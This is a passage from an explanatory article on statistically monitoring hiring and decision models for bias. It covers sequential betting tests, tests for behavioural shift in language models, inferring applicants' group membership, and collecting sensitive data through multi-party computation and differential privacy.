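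In the earlier paired test of 500 résumés, the model selected only the man's version 35 times and only the woman's version 15 times. With λ fixed at 0.2, the score ends at 1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁵ = 20.8, just high enough to raise an alarm. The one-off test gave a probability below 1 in 100 for the same results, so the test that can be checked at any time is somewhat less sensitive. In the full method, the software adjusts λ using earlier results and can make it negative to bet on the other group.

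Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only with very high false alarm rates. With a correction that halved the significance level at each check, they were usually slower than the betting method. The betting method can also detect a gap that opens after a model changes, but it may miss one that soon closes.

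An employer that tolerates small gaps will find it hardest to detect gaps just above its limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used another sequential test on small networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With a tolerance of five points, the test needed an average of about 190 to 215 queries when the gap was 17 points, and about 2,350 to 2,400 when it was 9. When they compared true positive rates, 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive at gaps of about 8 points. A fixed test that used all 3,362 available cases got the right answer every time. An inconclusive result should therefore lead to more testing, because treating it as a pass would miss many real violations.

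The deployer can also test whether the model's behaviour has changed. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to an original model and an altered one, scored the answers for toxicity, and used a betting test to compare the scores. The test detected changes with hundreds of prompts and kept false alarms below 5%. A deployer would need to save the original model's answers in case the provider retires that model. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the deployer would still have to check whether the model has become more biased.

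### Monitoring without group labels

Employers often don't know which groups their real applicants belong to, so they can't compare interview rates directly.

One option is to infer group membership. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Regulators used it to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, though critics argued that it exaggerated disparities.

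*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how that can happen, using the example of a lender that approves everyone from a high-income neighbourhood and nobody from a low-income one.

| Neighbourhood | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | All |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | None |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's largest group would count all 100 approved people as group A and all 100 rejected people as group B, and so would estimate a gap of 100 points.

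Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly, so each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives the correct 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender favoured group A within each neighbourhood, the method would understate the gap, because it assigns both groups the neighbourhood's average approval rate. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that it is generally impossible to determine a disparity exactly from such clues alone. An inferred gap is therefore worth investigating, but it is a poor basis for a precise claim.

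Another option is to ask people for their sensitive information directly. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, developed with a European job platform that has more than ten million candidates. An independent organisation asks candidates for the information after they learn the hiring result, and the employer takes no part in collecting it. This makes it easier for candidates to refuse, which matters because European data protection law requires consent to be freely given.

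The timing can bias the data, however, because the result may affect who answers. Suppose an employer selects 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men. If half of the selected women answer but only a quarter of the rejected ones do, the data will include 350 women, of whom 200 (57%) were selected. If selected and rejected men are equally likely to answer, the men's rate in the data will stay at 40%, and the data will show a 17-point gap even though the employer selected women and men at the same rate.

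The system protects the answers with multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a total without seeing one another's data. In a simplified version, software codes a woman as 1 and a man as 0, then splits each code into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 738 and −737 for a woman. The platform keeps one number and the independent organisation keeps the other, and neither number on its own reveals her gender. Each side adds up its numbers for the selected candidates, and adding the two sums gives the number of selected women.

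This calculation adds no error, but it can't correct for people who didn't answer. The result can also reveal personal information when a group is very small. If only one disabled person applied for a job, the selection rate for disabled applicants shows whether that person was selected.

Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the totals. If the noise changes the number of people selected by three, the selection rate shifts by 0.3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 but by 15 points in a group of 20. He and colleagues chose multi-party computation partly because hiring samples are often small. They also recommend telling users the minimum number of candidates needed for a meaningful result. Some small groups will fall below that minimum and have no reliable figure.
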